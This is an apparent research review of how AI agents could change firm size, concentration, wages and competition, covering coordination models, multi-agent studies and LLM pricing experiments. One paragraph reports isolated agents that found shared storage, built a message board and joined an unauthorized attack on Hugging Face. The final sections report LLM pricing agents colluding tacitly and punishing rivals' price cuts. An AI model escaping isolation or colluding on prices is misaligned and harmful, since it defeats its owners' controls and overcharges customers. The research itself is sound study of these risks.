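The firm's best size is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Workers' competence does not affect the best size. If every worker became twice as competent, the firm would just produce twice as much.

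The table shows output per worker for a competence of 5, calculated from the formula.

| Workers or copies in the firm | Coordination 0.75 | Coordination 0.95 | Coordination 1 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 35.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 18.2 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 57.4 |

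When coordination is exactly 1, a firm gains almost nothing by growing beyond a hundred members. At 1.05, each time a large firm doubles in size, its output per worker rises by about 3.5%, so a rival half its size always has higher unit costs.

The firms in the example sell in two markets. Money is measured so that one copy costs 1 to run, and a person who stays out of production gets 0.25. In the large market, buyers will pay 0.30 a unit for everything fourteen people can make, but the price falls if copies add enough output. In the small market, buyers would take at most 200 units, even at a price of zero.

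Before AI arrives, everyone works for the large market. Without the coordinators, the twelve specialists would form two firms of six, make 13.8 units each and earn 4.13. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the best size to seven. Each coordinator then earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 alone, and the specialists' pay rises slightly to 4.15.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms run copies of an AI, and compare four levels of ability.

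| AI | Task skills | Coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone. In firms of seven, its copies make 4.95 units each, so a unit costs 0.20. Competition among AI firms lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to 0.20. People in teams with complementary skills still make about 13 units each, more than twice as much as a copy, so all fourteen keep their jobs. But they have to sell at the lower price, and the specialists' pay falls by 30%.

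When the AI's task skills are raised above any human's, the cost of a unit falls below 0.03, but the best AI firms still have only seven copies. The coordinators move into AI firms and earn more than the specialists, because coding and writing have become cheap but good coordination has not.

The pay cuts are less severe when measured in goods. In every row of the table, a specialist's pay buys about 14 units of output at the price in her market. She is worse off to the extent that she spends her pay on things AI has not made cheaper, such as housing.

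Supercooperative AI has modest skills but coordination of 1.60. A large firm's cost of making Q units is then roughly proportional to Q^(1/1.60), so a thousand times as much output costs only 75 times as much. Splitting production among several firms would therefore cost more. Imas and colleagues prove that as a market becomes very large, one firm makes nearly everything, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index approaches 10,000. If AI coordination is below 1, the industry instead grows by adding more firms of limited size, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero.

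The small market can still support human firms. By the paper's formula, an AI-only firm could make the 180 units sold there with about seven copies, for 0.038 each. Specialists could make a unit for 0.018 if each accepted the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. All twelve keep working, but about half of the coordinators' time goes unused because the copies coordinate so well themselves.

With superintelligent AI, both coordinators are unemployed and the specialists earn barely more than their fallback option would pay. The paper stops just past the threshold and does not examine what happens to them if the AI improves further.

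A firm that dominates its market can end up running fewer copies even as its sales grow. Once coordination is above 1, further improvement lets fewer copies do the same work, so the firm runs fewer of them unless customers buy enough extra output to make up for this.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

People lose their jobs slowly or all at once, depending on whether they work in the same firms as the copies. Imas and colleagues show this with two versions of the example in which a person's fallback and the cost of a copy are both 1.

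In one version, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A single firm of people and copies serves the small market. It employs 4.58 specialists at first (the calculation allows fractions of a person), 2.39 when the AI's skills reach 3.15, and none at about 3.30. Pay stays at the fallback throughout.

In the other version, the AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. At 0.80, a copy makes 12.2 units and a specialist in a human team of six makes 13.8. The copy matches the specialist when its coordination reaches about 0.852. Just above that level, AI firms undercut the human firms, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero. By then, the specialists' wage premium has already fallen from 0.14 to zero.

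The last improvement before the drop is no larger than the earlier ones. Imas and colleagues warn that a change in coordination too small to appear on any benchmark could reorganize an economy near such a threshold, while large gains in competence could cause little reorganization in an economy far from it.

Job losses are gradual when firms do best with a mix of people and copies, which is likely if their skills complement each other. They are sudden when all-human and all-AI firms both do better than mixed ones. This can happen if one group is both more productive and better at coordinating, since the two advantages reinforce each other as its share of the firm grows. As AI coordination improves, an economy can move from gradual job losses to sudden ones.

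### What a firm will pay for a person

As in Restrepo's economy, a firm that can change how many people and copies it uses will pay a person up to the cost of the copies it would need to do her work.

Coordination can raise her pay above what her task skills would justify. In an AI-only firm at its best size, a small advantage in coordination adds

(her coordination − the AI's coordination) × ln(1 + m)

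to her value, measured in copies. With supercompetent AI, a coordinator's task skills are worth only 1/12 of a copy. Her coordination adds (0.97 − 0.78) × ln 8, or about 0.39, which brings her pay to the 0.48 in the table. Because of the logarithm, the same advantage is worth more in a larger firm.

In another example, an AI is twice as productive as people at every task, people's fallback is 60% of the cost of a copy, and human coordination is 0.95. People still keep some jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.88.

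Better AI also changes pay by changing firms. Imas and colleagues divide a change in a worker's pay into a technology effect, which is the change if her employer kept the same size and staff, and a reorganization effect, which comes from the employer adjusting both. The two can have opposite signs. In one of their calculations, better AI makes a human coordinator less valuable to the firm as it stands, but it also leads the firm to grow, and a larger firm has more use for her. Her pay rises for a while before it falls. Without the reorganization, her pay would have fallen from the start.

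Reorganization can also lower wages by removing the employers that kept them up, even if those employers produced almost none of the industry's output. In another example, two tiny human firms survive beside much larger AI firms and pay their workers a premium. When AI coordination passes 1 in a very large market, the AI firms undercut the human firms, and pay falls to the fallback.

### If nobody else can enter

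The giant firm in this theory earns no monopoly profit because entry is free. An outsider can propose to replace the entire industry with new firms, prices and wages, and the proposal succeeds if the outsider makes a profit and no customer or worker is worse off.

Breaking even is harder for real firms with increasing returns. At a coordination of 1.60, one more unit costs a large firm only about five eighths of its average cost, so if it charged every customer that amount, it would lose about three eighths of its spending. The paper avoids this problem by treating customers as a single group that agrees to buy the whole output at average cost. Real customers buy separately, so the firm would have to charge each of them at least average cost and would sell somewhat less than the theory predicts.

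If rivals could not enter, the giant firm could charge far more. In a very large market, its cost per unit is close to zero, and free entry keeps the price close to zero too. With the paper's demand curve, a monopolist protected from entry would charge 0.15 and sell half as much as under free entry. It would take half of the gains that customers would have had. Customers would keep a quarter, and the last quarter would be lost because people willing to pay less than 0.15 would not buy. Human teams could gain if they could still sell independently. At a price of 0.15, a specialist in a team of six could earn about 2.07, compared with 0.41 in the table.

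Exclusive access to a model could create a monopoly without any improvement in coordination. Suppose only one company may run copies of minimal AGI. It could organize them into thousands of teams of seven. Fourteen people could supply very little of the large market, so the company would charge about 0.25 instead of the competitive price of 0.20 and again sell half as much. One owner can have many efficient organizations, even though the threshold of 1 determines how large the most efficient organization is.

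The theory also assumes that firms can rent any number of copies at a constant price. With coordination at 1.05, making a large firm ten times bigger raises output per copy by about 12%, so a 12% rise in the price of compute would cancel the gain. The formula also keeps coordination constant as a firm grows. If copies worked together better as their number rose to 10,000 but worse beyond that, several large firms would share a big market. Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to prevent the extreme outcome.

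### How well do teams of copies coordinate now?

Researchers could test whether copies are near the threshold by giving each copy the same amount of compute, adding more copies and measuring total output. Imas and colleagues call for such tests. The closest figures they cite come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2026 estimates imply that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At those rates, 100 agents would produce 9 to 23 times as much as one agent. Using these estimates as coordination scores in the paper's formula gives a best firm size of between two and five copies.

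This does not show that copies coordinate worse than people. The human scores of 0.75 and 0.97 are invented for the example, and nobody has measured a human equivalent.

Ord's figures also leave out speed. Suppose one agent would take 30 days and $1,000 of compute to audit a client. With the higher exponent, 100 agents would finish in about 31 hours and use about $4,400 of compute. A client in a hurry might pay the difference, so a firm with a large team could win business even without lower costs.

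Adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. Ord later suggested that this might change for very long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol can process about 1 million tokens at once, and an agent that reasons past that limit has to replace its earlier work with a summary. This could hurt its performance enough to make a team competitive. But team members also have to rely on summaries of each other's work, so Ord was unsure how much difference the limit would make.

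Research on failures in multi-agent systems suggests that copying agents does not remove the ordinary problems of organizing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of teams of agents built on large language models (LLMs). The six systems whose success rates it compared failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, though they faced different tests, so the rates are not directly comparable. The paper attributes only 37% of the failures to misalignment between agents, such as poor communication or conflicting aims, so Imas and colleagues go too far in citing these numbers as evidence of severe friction between agents. Other failures came from unclear instructions and roles, or from inadequate checking of the results. The systems also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are far weaker than today's models.

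*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that the failures in these records fit almost perfectly into the categories researchers use for human organizations. The remedies managers already use, such as clearer roles and better reviews, may therefore also help teams of copies.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and total compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70%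 lower than a single agent. On web search, teams whose agents talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher.

When a team has a fixed compute budget, each member gets less compute, and members lose information when they condense what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues found that teams can also amplify errors, by 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. Using a team generally stopped helping once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back to test it. They compared ways to organize a team, not steadily larger teams, so we can't tell from their results whether coordination is above or below 1.

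*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent, given the same tools and information as a team of agents, often matched or beat the team at much lower cost.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents working on application development tasks. Tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, so this result does not show that eight is the theory's best firm size, or that eight agents were the cheapest way to build an application.

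Organizing AI agents better can greatly improve their results even when the model stays the same. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Large teams of agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Cursor compared an older way of organizing the agents with a redesigned one, using the same models and time limit, and graded the results on a test suite that the agents did not know about. After four hours, the redesigned teams passed 73% to 85% of the tests, while the older ones passed 11% to 77%. All the redesigned teams eventually passed every test.

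Using Grok 4.5, the older team made 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the redesigned team. Much of this work was wasted. Its agents ran into more than 70,000 conflicts by changing the same code at once, and they built three separate packages to handle SQL, the language of database queries. The redesigned team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its planners divided up the work and made the design decisions, other agents wrote the code, and a neutral agent settled conflicts. The agents also kept a shared guide for later ones.

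The theory assigns each AI a fixed coordination score, but in this experiment the same model coordinated badly under one set of rules and well under another. A firm might therefore lead in coordination because of its methods rather than its model, and rivals could copy those methods once they learned of them, as they can by reading Lin's account.

The cheapest team also mixed models. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model doing the rest cost $1,339, while using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565. Lin's results do not show increasing returns, however, because they compare two ways of organizing agents, not teams of different sizes.

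Developers are still learning how to train copies to work together. In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to the abilities of single agents. OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on unsolved mathematical problems, but agents trained together easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the task.

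Agents have also coordinated on a large scale when nobody wanted them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined an unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work. But it suggests that copies may already be better at working together than at working toward their owner's goal. The theory's coordination score combines these two abilities, and a firm of copies would need both to keep benefiting as it grows.

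## If every firm can rent the same AI workers, do large or small firms gain?

A large accounting firm and its smallest rival can rent copies of the same model at the same price per token, so neither has better AI workers. The large firm may still gain more, because it can spread the cost of learning to use them over more clients. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, argue that this advantage raises concentration at first, but that concentration falls once enough smaller firms use AI too. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the paper in August as an incomplete draft.

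### The cost of getting started

In the paper's model, each firm sells its own version of a product, and some firms are more productive than others. A firm can keep using ordinary staff or pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. This cost covers reorganizing the work, protecting data and training employees, on top of the price of the AI itself.

Suppose adopting AI costs an accounting firm a fixed $200,000 a year, and renting copies cuts its other costs by 10%, net of compute. The firm gains only if those other costs exceed $2 million. If cheaper compute raises the saving to 25%, the threshold drops to $800,000. In the model, more productive firms pay more to adopt AI but gain even more from it, so the most productive firms adopt first.

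Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. In a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, about 18% of businesses used AI, and those businesses employed about 32% of workers. The average user therefore had about twice as many employees as the average non-user.

### Two effects of cheaper AI

When AI becomes cheaper, the firms that already use it can lower their prices and sell more. Because these firms are mostly large, concentration rises. But smaller firms also start using AI as it becomes cheaper, and they take sales from the leaders. The table illustrates both effects with invented figures for a market of one large firm and six small ones.

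| Situation | Large firm's sales | Sales of each small firm | Large firm's share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 40 | 10 | 40% | 2,200 |
| Only the large firm uses AI | 60 | 10 | 50% | 2,917 |
| AI becomes cheaper and all seven use it | 66 | 15 | 42% | 2,345 |

The large firm keeps growing between the second and third rows, but the small firms grow faster.

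Firooz and colleagues measure concentration by the share of sales that goes to the largest 10% of firms. In their model, this share rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then falls. As the cost of starting to use AI drops, the share follows a similar rise and fall. The first firms drawn in by the lower cost are already among the largest 10%, so their growth adds to that group's share, while later adopters come from outside the group.

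Since 18% of US businesses already use AI, the paper predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration. But the fitted model gives an adoption rate of 15.2%, not 18%, which is almost exactly the point at which further adoption starts to reduce concentration. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI also differ. A survey of senior executives in four countries during the same months put the figure at about 70%, and fitting the model to that number could also move the turning point.

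The model fixes the number of firms selling goods, so a small firm can start using AI but nobody can start a new firm. Its firms also have human staff. An adopter spends 70% of its combined budget for AI and skilled operators on the operators, and it employs other workers too. A company staffed entirely by AI copies would not have to reorganize old procedures or retrain employees, so it might profit from AI at a much smaller size.

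However, the model assumes that producing one more unit costs a firm the same amount however large it becomes. This rules out the coordination gains that let one firm take over a market in Imas and colleagues' theory. The model also assumes many competing AI suppliers, so it cannot show how a dominant supplier would affect the firms that rent from it.

In the model, a small tax on the sales of firms that use AI would raise concentration, even though those firms are mostly large. A subsidy of about 3% of their sales would reduce concentration and benefit consumers by about as much as a 0.35% rise in consumption. The subsidy leads smaller firms to start using AI, and it encourages large firms to produce more when they would otherwise limit output to keep prices high.

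### Why markups can rise as concentration falls

A firm's markup in the model depends on how sensitive its customers are to price. If a 1% price increase costs the firm e% of its sales, the most profitable markup is

e/(e − 1), where e = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

and q is the firm's output relative to a typical firm's. Customers of larger firms are less sensitive, so those firms charge more relative to their costs.

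| Output relative to a typical firm | Price sensitivity (e) | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.24 |

Cheaper AI lowers costs for every firm that uses it, but each firm cuts its price by a smaller percentage than its costs fall. For example, if a typical firm's cost per set of accounts falls from $100 to $80 and it lowers its price from $116 to $95, its markup rises from 1.16 to 1.19. If many small firms do the same, the average markup can rise while sales spread over more firms.

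Lowering the cost of starting to use AI has a different effect, because it doesn't reduce the running costs of firms that already use it. The average markup rises at first, then falls once small firms, which have lower markups, gain market share. In both cases, the model assumes that firms set prices independently even when they rent the same AI.

### Before and after 2019

Early evidence suggested that AI favored large firms. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used résumés to count the AI specialists at listed US companies outside the technology sector. Between 2010 and 2018, companies whose share of AI specialists grew by one standard deviation more than average (a typical difference between companies) grew 19.5% more in sales and 18.1% more in employment. The link was much stronger among companies that were already large.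 They grew by introducing new products, and their sales per worker did not rise.

The industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. One standard deviation more AI investment was associated with an extra 120 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and an extra 1.4 percentage points of market share for the largest firm. Both estimates are statistically weak once the analysis accounts for each industry's initial size and wages.

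At that time, a company that wanted to forecast demand or recognize images usually had to hire scarce specialists to build a system. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they included purchased AI software, but no company could yet rent AI that could do an accountant's varied work. Renting removes part of the fixed cost of adopting AI, although a firm must still change how it operates.

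Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry analysis using job advertisements that mention AI skills, and extended it to 2025. For industries with at least five listed firms, the table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share of such advertisements.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +0.262 | +0.006 |
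| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Logarithm of the markup | +0.052 | +0.042 |

A rise of 0.262 in the logarithm means the index rose by about 30%. The later estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so it rules out a link as strong as the one estimated earlier.

The evidence on markups is less consistent. When the analysis includes industries with fewer than five listed firms, the link for 2010–2018 disappears, while the link for the later period remains at 0.035. The paper interprets the positive link in both periods as a sign that AI spread mainly because it became cheaper, not because it became easier to adopt. That inference is doubtful if the earlier link depends on which industries are included.

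Job advertisements are also a poor measure of which firms rent AI workers. A small firm that buys a subscription for its accountants may never advertise for AI skills. Such firms have probably become much more common since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the later figures may mostly reflect which firms build their own AI systems. The keyword search could also pick up irrelevant jobs, since its list includes "transformers", a word that appears in advertisements for electricians. The sales figures cover only listed companies, so they miss the small private firms that matter most to this question.

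These results are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A leading firm that is growing for other reasons can afford to hire more AI specialists. The second period also includes the pandemic, which affected industries very differently. The figures are consistent with the theory that concentration rises and then falls, but also with AI having had little effect on concentration in either period.

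### Computing power and data

In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in the University of Basel's *New Publication by Kumar Rishabh*, Roxana Mihet, Kumar Rishabh and Orlando Gomes distinguish technologies that make a firm's own data more valuable from those that make up for having little data. In their model, firms need computing power to learn from raw data, and without enough computing power, more data only confuses them. Cheaper computing therefore gives the most help to firms with a lot of data. Data that someone else has already processed helps firms that lack computing power, and so reduces concentration.

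The paper tests this with two events: the launch of Amazon Web Services in 2006 and the introduction of the transformer design in 2017. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary, Amazon's cheap rented computing favored large firms with a lot of data and raised concentration, while the transformer helped smaller firms that used little AI, and concentration fell.

A rented AI worker provides both computing power and general knowledge drawn from its training text. A large accounting firm can use the computing power to analyze decades of client records. A new firm has no such records, but it gets the same knowledge of tax and bookkeeping. Small firms should therefore gain most in work that depends on general knowledge, such as preparing ordinary tax returns, and large firms in work that depends on private records, such as estimating which clients will pay late.

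Evidence from China differs somewhat. Yao Lu, Gordon Phillips and Jia Yang found that cheaper cloud computing led more firms to open, close and merge in industries that depend on it. AI did not affect how many firms opened, but it made larger firms less likely to close. These findings come from the study's abstract, which the blogger himaginary (2024) reproduces in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*. The study dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence about today's AI agents.

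In one version of the Federal Reserve model, firms can improve their AI with private data from their own sales. This gives large firms an extra advantage, but concentration still rises and then falls as more firms adopt AI.

### A simulated market for AI workers

If clients prefer the worker with the best reputation, and that worker can take any number of jobs at once, it might get nearly all the work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* examines this possibility with a simulated freelance platform. In each round, the platform lists jobs of various types, each with a budget. An agent can either bid for jobs or spend the round training in one skill. Clients cannot see an agent's true skill, but they can see its reputation, which depends mostly on its recent work of the same type. The platform ranks bids by a score, with some random variation:

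score = R^0.6/P^0.4,

where R is the agent's reputation as a fraction of the maximum and P is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. By this formula, an agent with three stars out of five must bid 35% less than one with four stars to get the same score.

The result on concentration comes from 100 agents that acted at random, not from language models. Concentration is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different specialties.

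The paper says that a single agent can dominate a market with one type of job, but a coefficient of 0.70 is far from single-agent dominance. The coefficient would also be 0.70 if 30 of the 100 agents split all the work equally. The paper reports that concentration rises when each agent can take more jobs at once, but its main text gives no figures for this.

In a separate test, eight language models and two simple bidding rules competed for 16 jobs per round. The top two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, won about 15% and 14% of the market. No agent could take more than three jobs per round, or 19% of those listed, so the test could not have produced a dominant agent. GPT-OSS-120B came first by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the job's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

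Even if one agent won most of the work, its copies could belong to a single company or work for a thousand small firms that rent them. The simulation does not distinguish between these cases, because each agent sells its work directly to clients and has its own reputation.

Reputation should also matter less when clients can check the work. The paper suggests that cheap and perfect checks would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price. That would help new firms more in invoice matching than in tax advice, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

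### What still separates firms that rent the same copies

Firms can get very different results from the same model, as Cursor did when it reorganized its agents. In another test on the simulated platform, every agent ran on GPT-5, but some had extra instructions to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3% of the market on average, compared with 9.7% for agents told only to reason step by step. The paper includes the instructions, so rivals can copy them too.

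Other know-how takes longer to acquire. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* measured how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms used rented cloud computers and found wide differences. Efficiency improved by 33% in the first year and leveled off only after four years. The firms that started out less efficient learned faster, which narrowed the differences by 60%. If learning to use AI copies follows a similar pattern, early adopters will have an advantage for several years, but much of it will be temporary. Copies might speed up this learning by teaching firms how to use them.

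In the mainly conceptual paper *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) add that access to a model does not guarantee equal access to useful agents. Some users can afford faster and more reliable versions, connect their agents to better databases, or run many more of them at once. The paper cites research in which larger numbers of agents did better on hard tasks, but also some in which very similar agents duplicated one another's work. A large computing budget may therefore give less of an advantage when the agents are all copies of one model.

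Money matters more when a firm can reuse what its AI copies produce. Suppose a firm wants software to automate its audits. Human engineers would charge $500,000, while copies could write and test it for $50,000 of compute.

| Who writes the software | Cost per client, firm with 5,000 clients | Cost per client, firm with 50 clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
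| Copies | $10 | $1,000 | $990 |

The larger firm still has the lower cost, but its advantage shrinks by 90%. The small firm could do even better by buying the software from a specialist that sells it to hundreds of firms.

Renting AI workers does much less to reduce the advantage of loyal customers. A new firm may do a client's accounts just as well and for less, but the client must first hear of it, trust it with confidential records and take the trouble to switch. The firm also needs enough capital or insurance to pay for serious mistakes. These requirements predate AI, but they will account for more of the difference between firms as skilled work becomes easier to rent. They favor established firms, which are often large, though a small practice may have clients who are just as loyal.

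Sharp and colleagues extend Hadfield and Koh's data loop by adding that better service could attract customers who supply more data. They also expect that cheap, widely available agents could let startups run operations that once required many employees. The loop is most likely to outweigh this benefit to startups where one customer's data improve the service for the next. In routine bookkeeping, where the rules are public and the client supplies the records, a new firm is at less of a disadvantage.

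### New firms and very small teams

AI seems to help people start businesses. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Junhui Jeff Cai and colleagues of official records on new companies. The study found that ChatGPT's release led more first-time founders and founders with few resources to start companies. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, apparently because AI did work that once would have required a partner or an employee. Fruits and Stout argue that AI therefore strengthens competition among the firms that use it, even if only a few companies develop the models. Their review comes from a policy group that opposes broad new rules for AI, and it uses this evidence to support that position.

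Many new firms can enter a market without reducing concentration much. Suppose one accounting firm has 40% of a market and 60 small firms have 1% each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,660. If 60 more small firms open and all 120 split the same 60% of sales equally, the index falls only to 1,630. Concentration would fall substantially only if the new firms won clients from the leader.

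Existing small firms have changed less. In an OECD survey cited in the same review, 31% of small and medium-sized businesses in seven countries used generative AI by 2024, and 83% of those users reported no change in the number of staff. The survey predates AI agents that can carry out long projects, so it is better evidence of how firms used chatbots than of how they will use copies that can replace a whole position.

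AI copies also make the number of employees a poor measure of a firm's size. An accounting practice with five people and 500 copies might serve as many clients as one with several hundred accountants, but employment statistics would count it as a very small business. If many such firms appeared, average employment per firm would fall even if a few of them took most of the sales.

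## Do rivals that use the same model still compete?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a poor measure of competition if firms do not set their prices separately. A market of a thousand equally sized accounting firms has an index of only 10, even if every firm lets a copy of the same model set its prices. Yet clients might pay almost as much as they would if one company owned all the firms.

Copies could keep prices high in three ways. They might learn that price cuts provoke retaliation and stop making them. They might choose the same high price because they reason alike from the same information. Or the company that supplies a pricing tool might design the tool, or choose among versions of it, so that customers rarely undercut one another. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs arrive at high prices without being told to.

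### When a price cut pays

Suppose two accounting firms each charge $100 a month for accounts that cost $60 to prepare. The table shows what happens if firm A cuts its price to $90. The client numbers are invented.

| Prices | A's clients | B's clients | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $100 | 100 | 100 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| A charges $90, B charges $100 | 160 | 50 | $4,800 | $2,000 |
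| Both charge $90 | 105 | 105 | $3,150 | $3,150 |

While B keeps its price at $100, A earns an extra $800 a month. Once B matches A's price cut, A earns $850 a month less than it did at the start. B has good reason to match, since doing so raises its profit from $2,000 to $3,150. If B takes a year to react, A gains $9,600, and it would take more than 11 months of matched prices to cancel that out. If B reacts within a day, A gains only about $27 before its earnings fall below their starting level.

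A's patience matters too. Let δ be the value to A today of a dollar of next month's profit. If B matches after one month and prices then stay at $90, the cut pays only if

800 > 850 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ < 0.48.

A firm about to run out of cash might value next month's dollar at less than 48 cents, but few others would. Pricing software makes price cuts even less attractive, because it can monitor a rival's prices all day and respond within minutes.

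### Learning to avoid price wars

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn this by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, an older AI method that keeps a running estimate of the profit each choice brings. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then returned to the high price. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that such programs may collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to try more prices makes them more competitive. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, so some economists doubted that real firms would use it.

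Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. Each copy received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own firm's sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

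One version of the instructions included a statement that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Firms given this version still charged about 1.69 on average over 21 runs of 300 rounds each. Firms whose instructions instead repeated that profit was important charged substantially more and earned close to the monopoly profit.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a copy's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The copy then set much higher prices, so the prospect of retaliation was at least part of the reason. When they repeated the main test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was 1.79.

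German gas stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behavior. They looked for stations that changed in at least two of four ways within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how quickly they reacted to rivals. About 20% of stations did. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption by the station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

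Margins rose by about 15% overall, but stations without local competitors saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Where they all did, the increase was almost 40%, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. After adopting, these stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, as firm B does in the example. The data do not show whether neighboring stations used the same software. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does not show whether sharing one program weakens it further.

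### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model might also settle on the same price without the threat of retaliation. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers, each run by a language model. The models were the cheapest from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. A unit again cost 1, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05.

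Before seeing any results, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each. In 4 of the 20 markets with four copies of Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing, yet the copies described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Opening prices varied widely among copies of GPT and among copies of DeepSeek, however, because a model's answers are partly random.

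The table shows how much of the extra profit from perfect collusion the sellers captured. Competitive profit counts as 0% and monopoly profit as 100%.

| Sellers in the market | Extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
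| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers did worse than competitive firms because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in markets with identical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical models.

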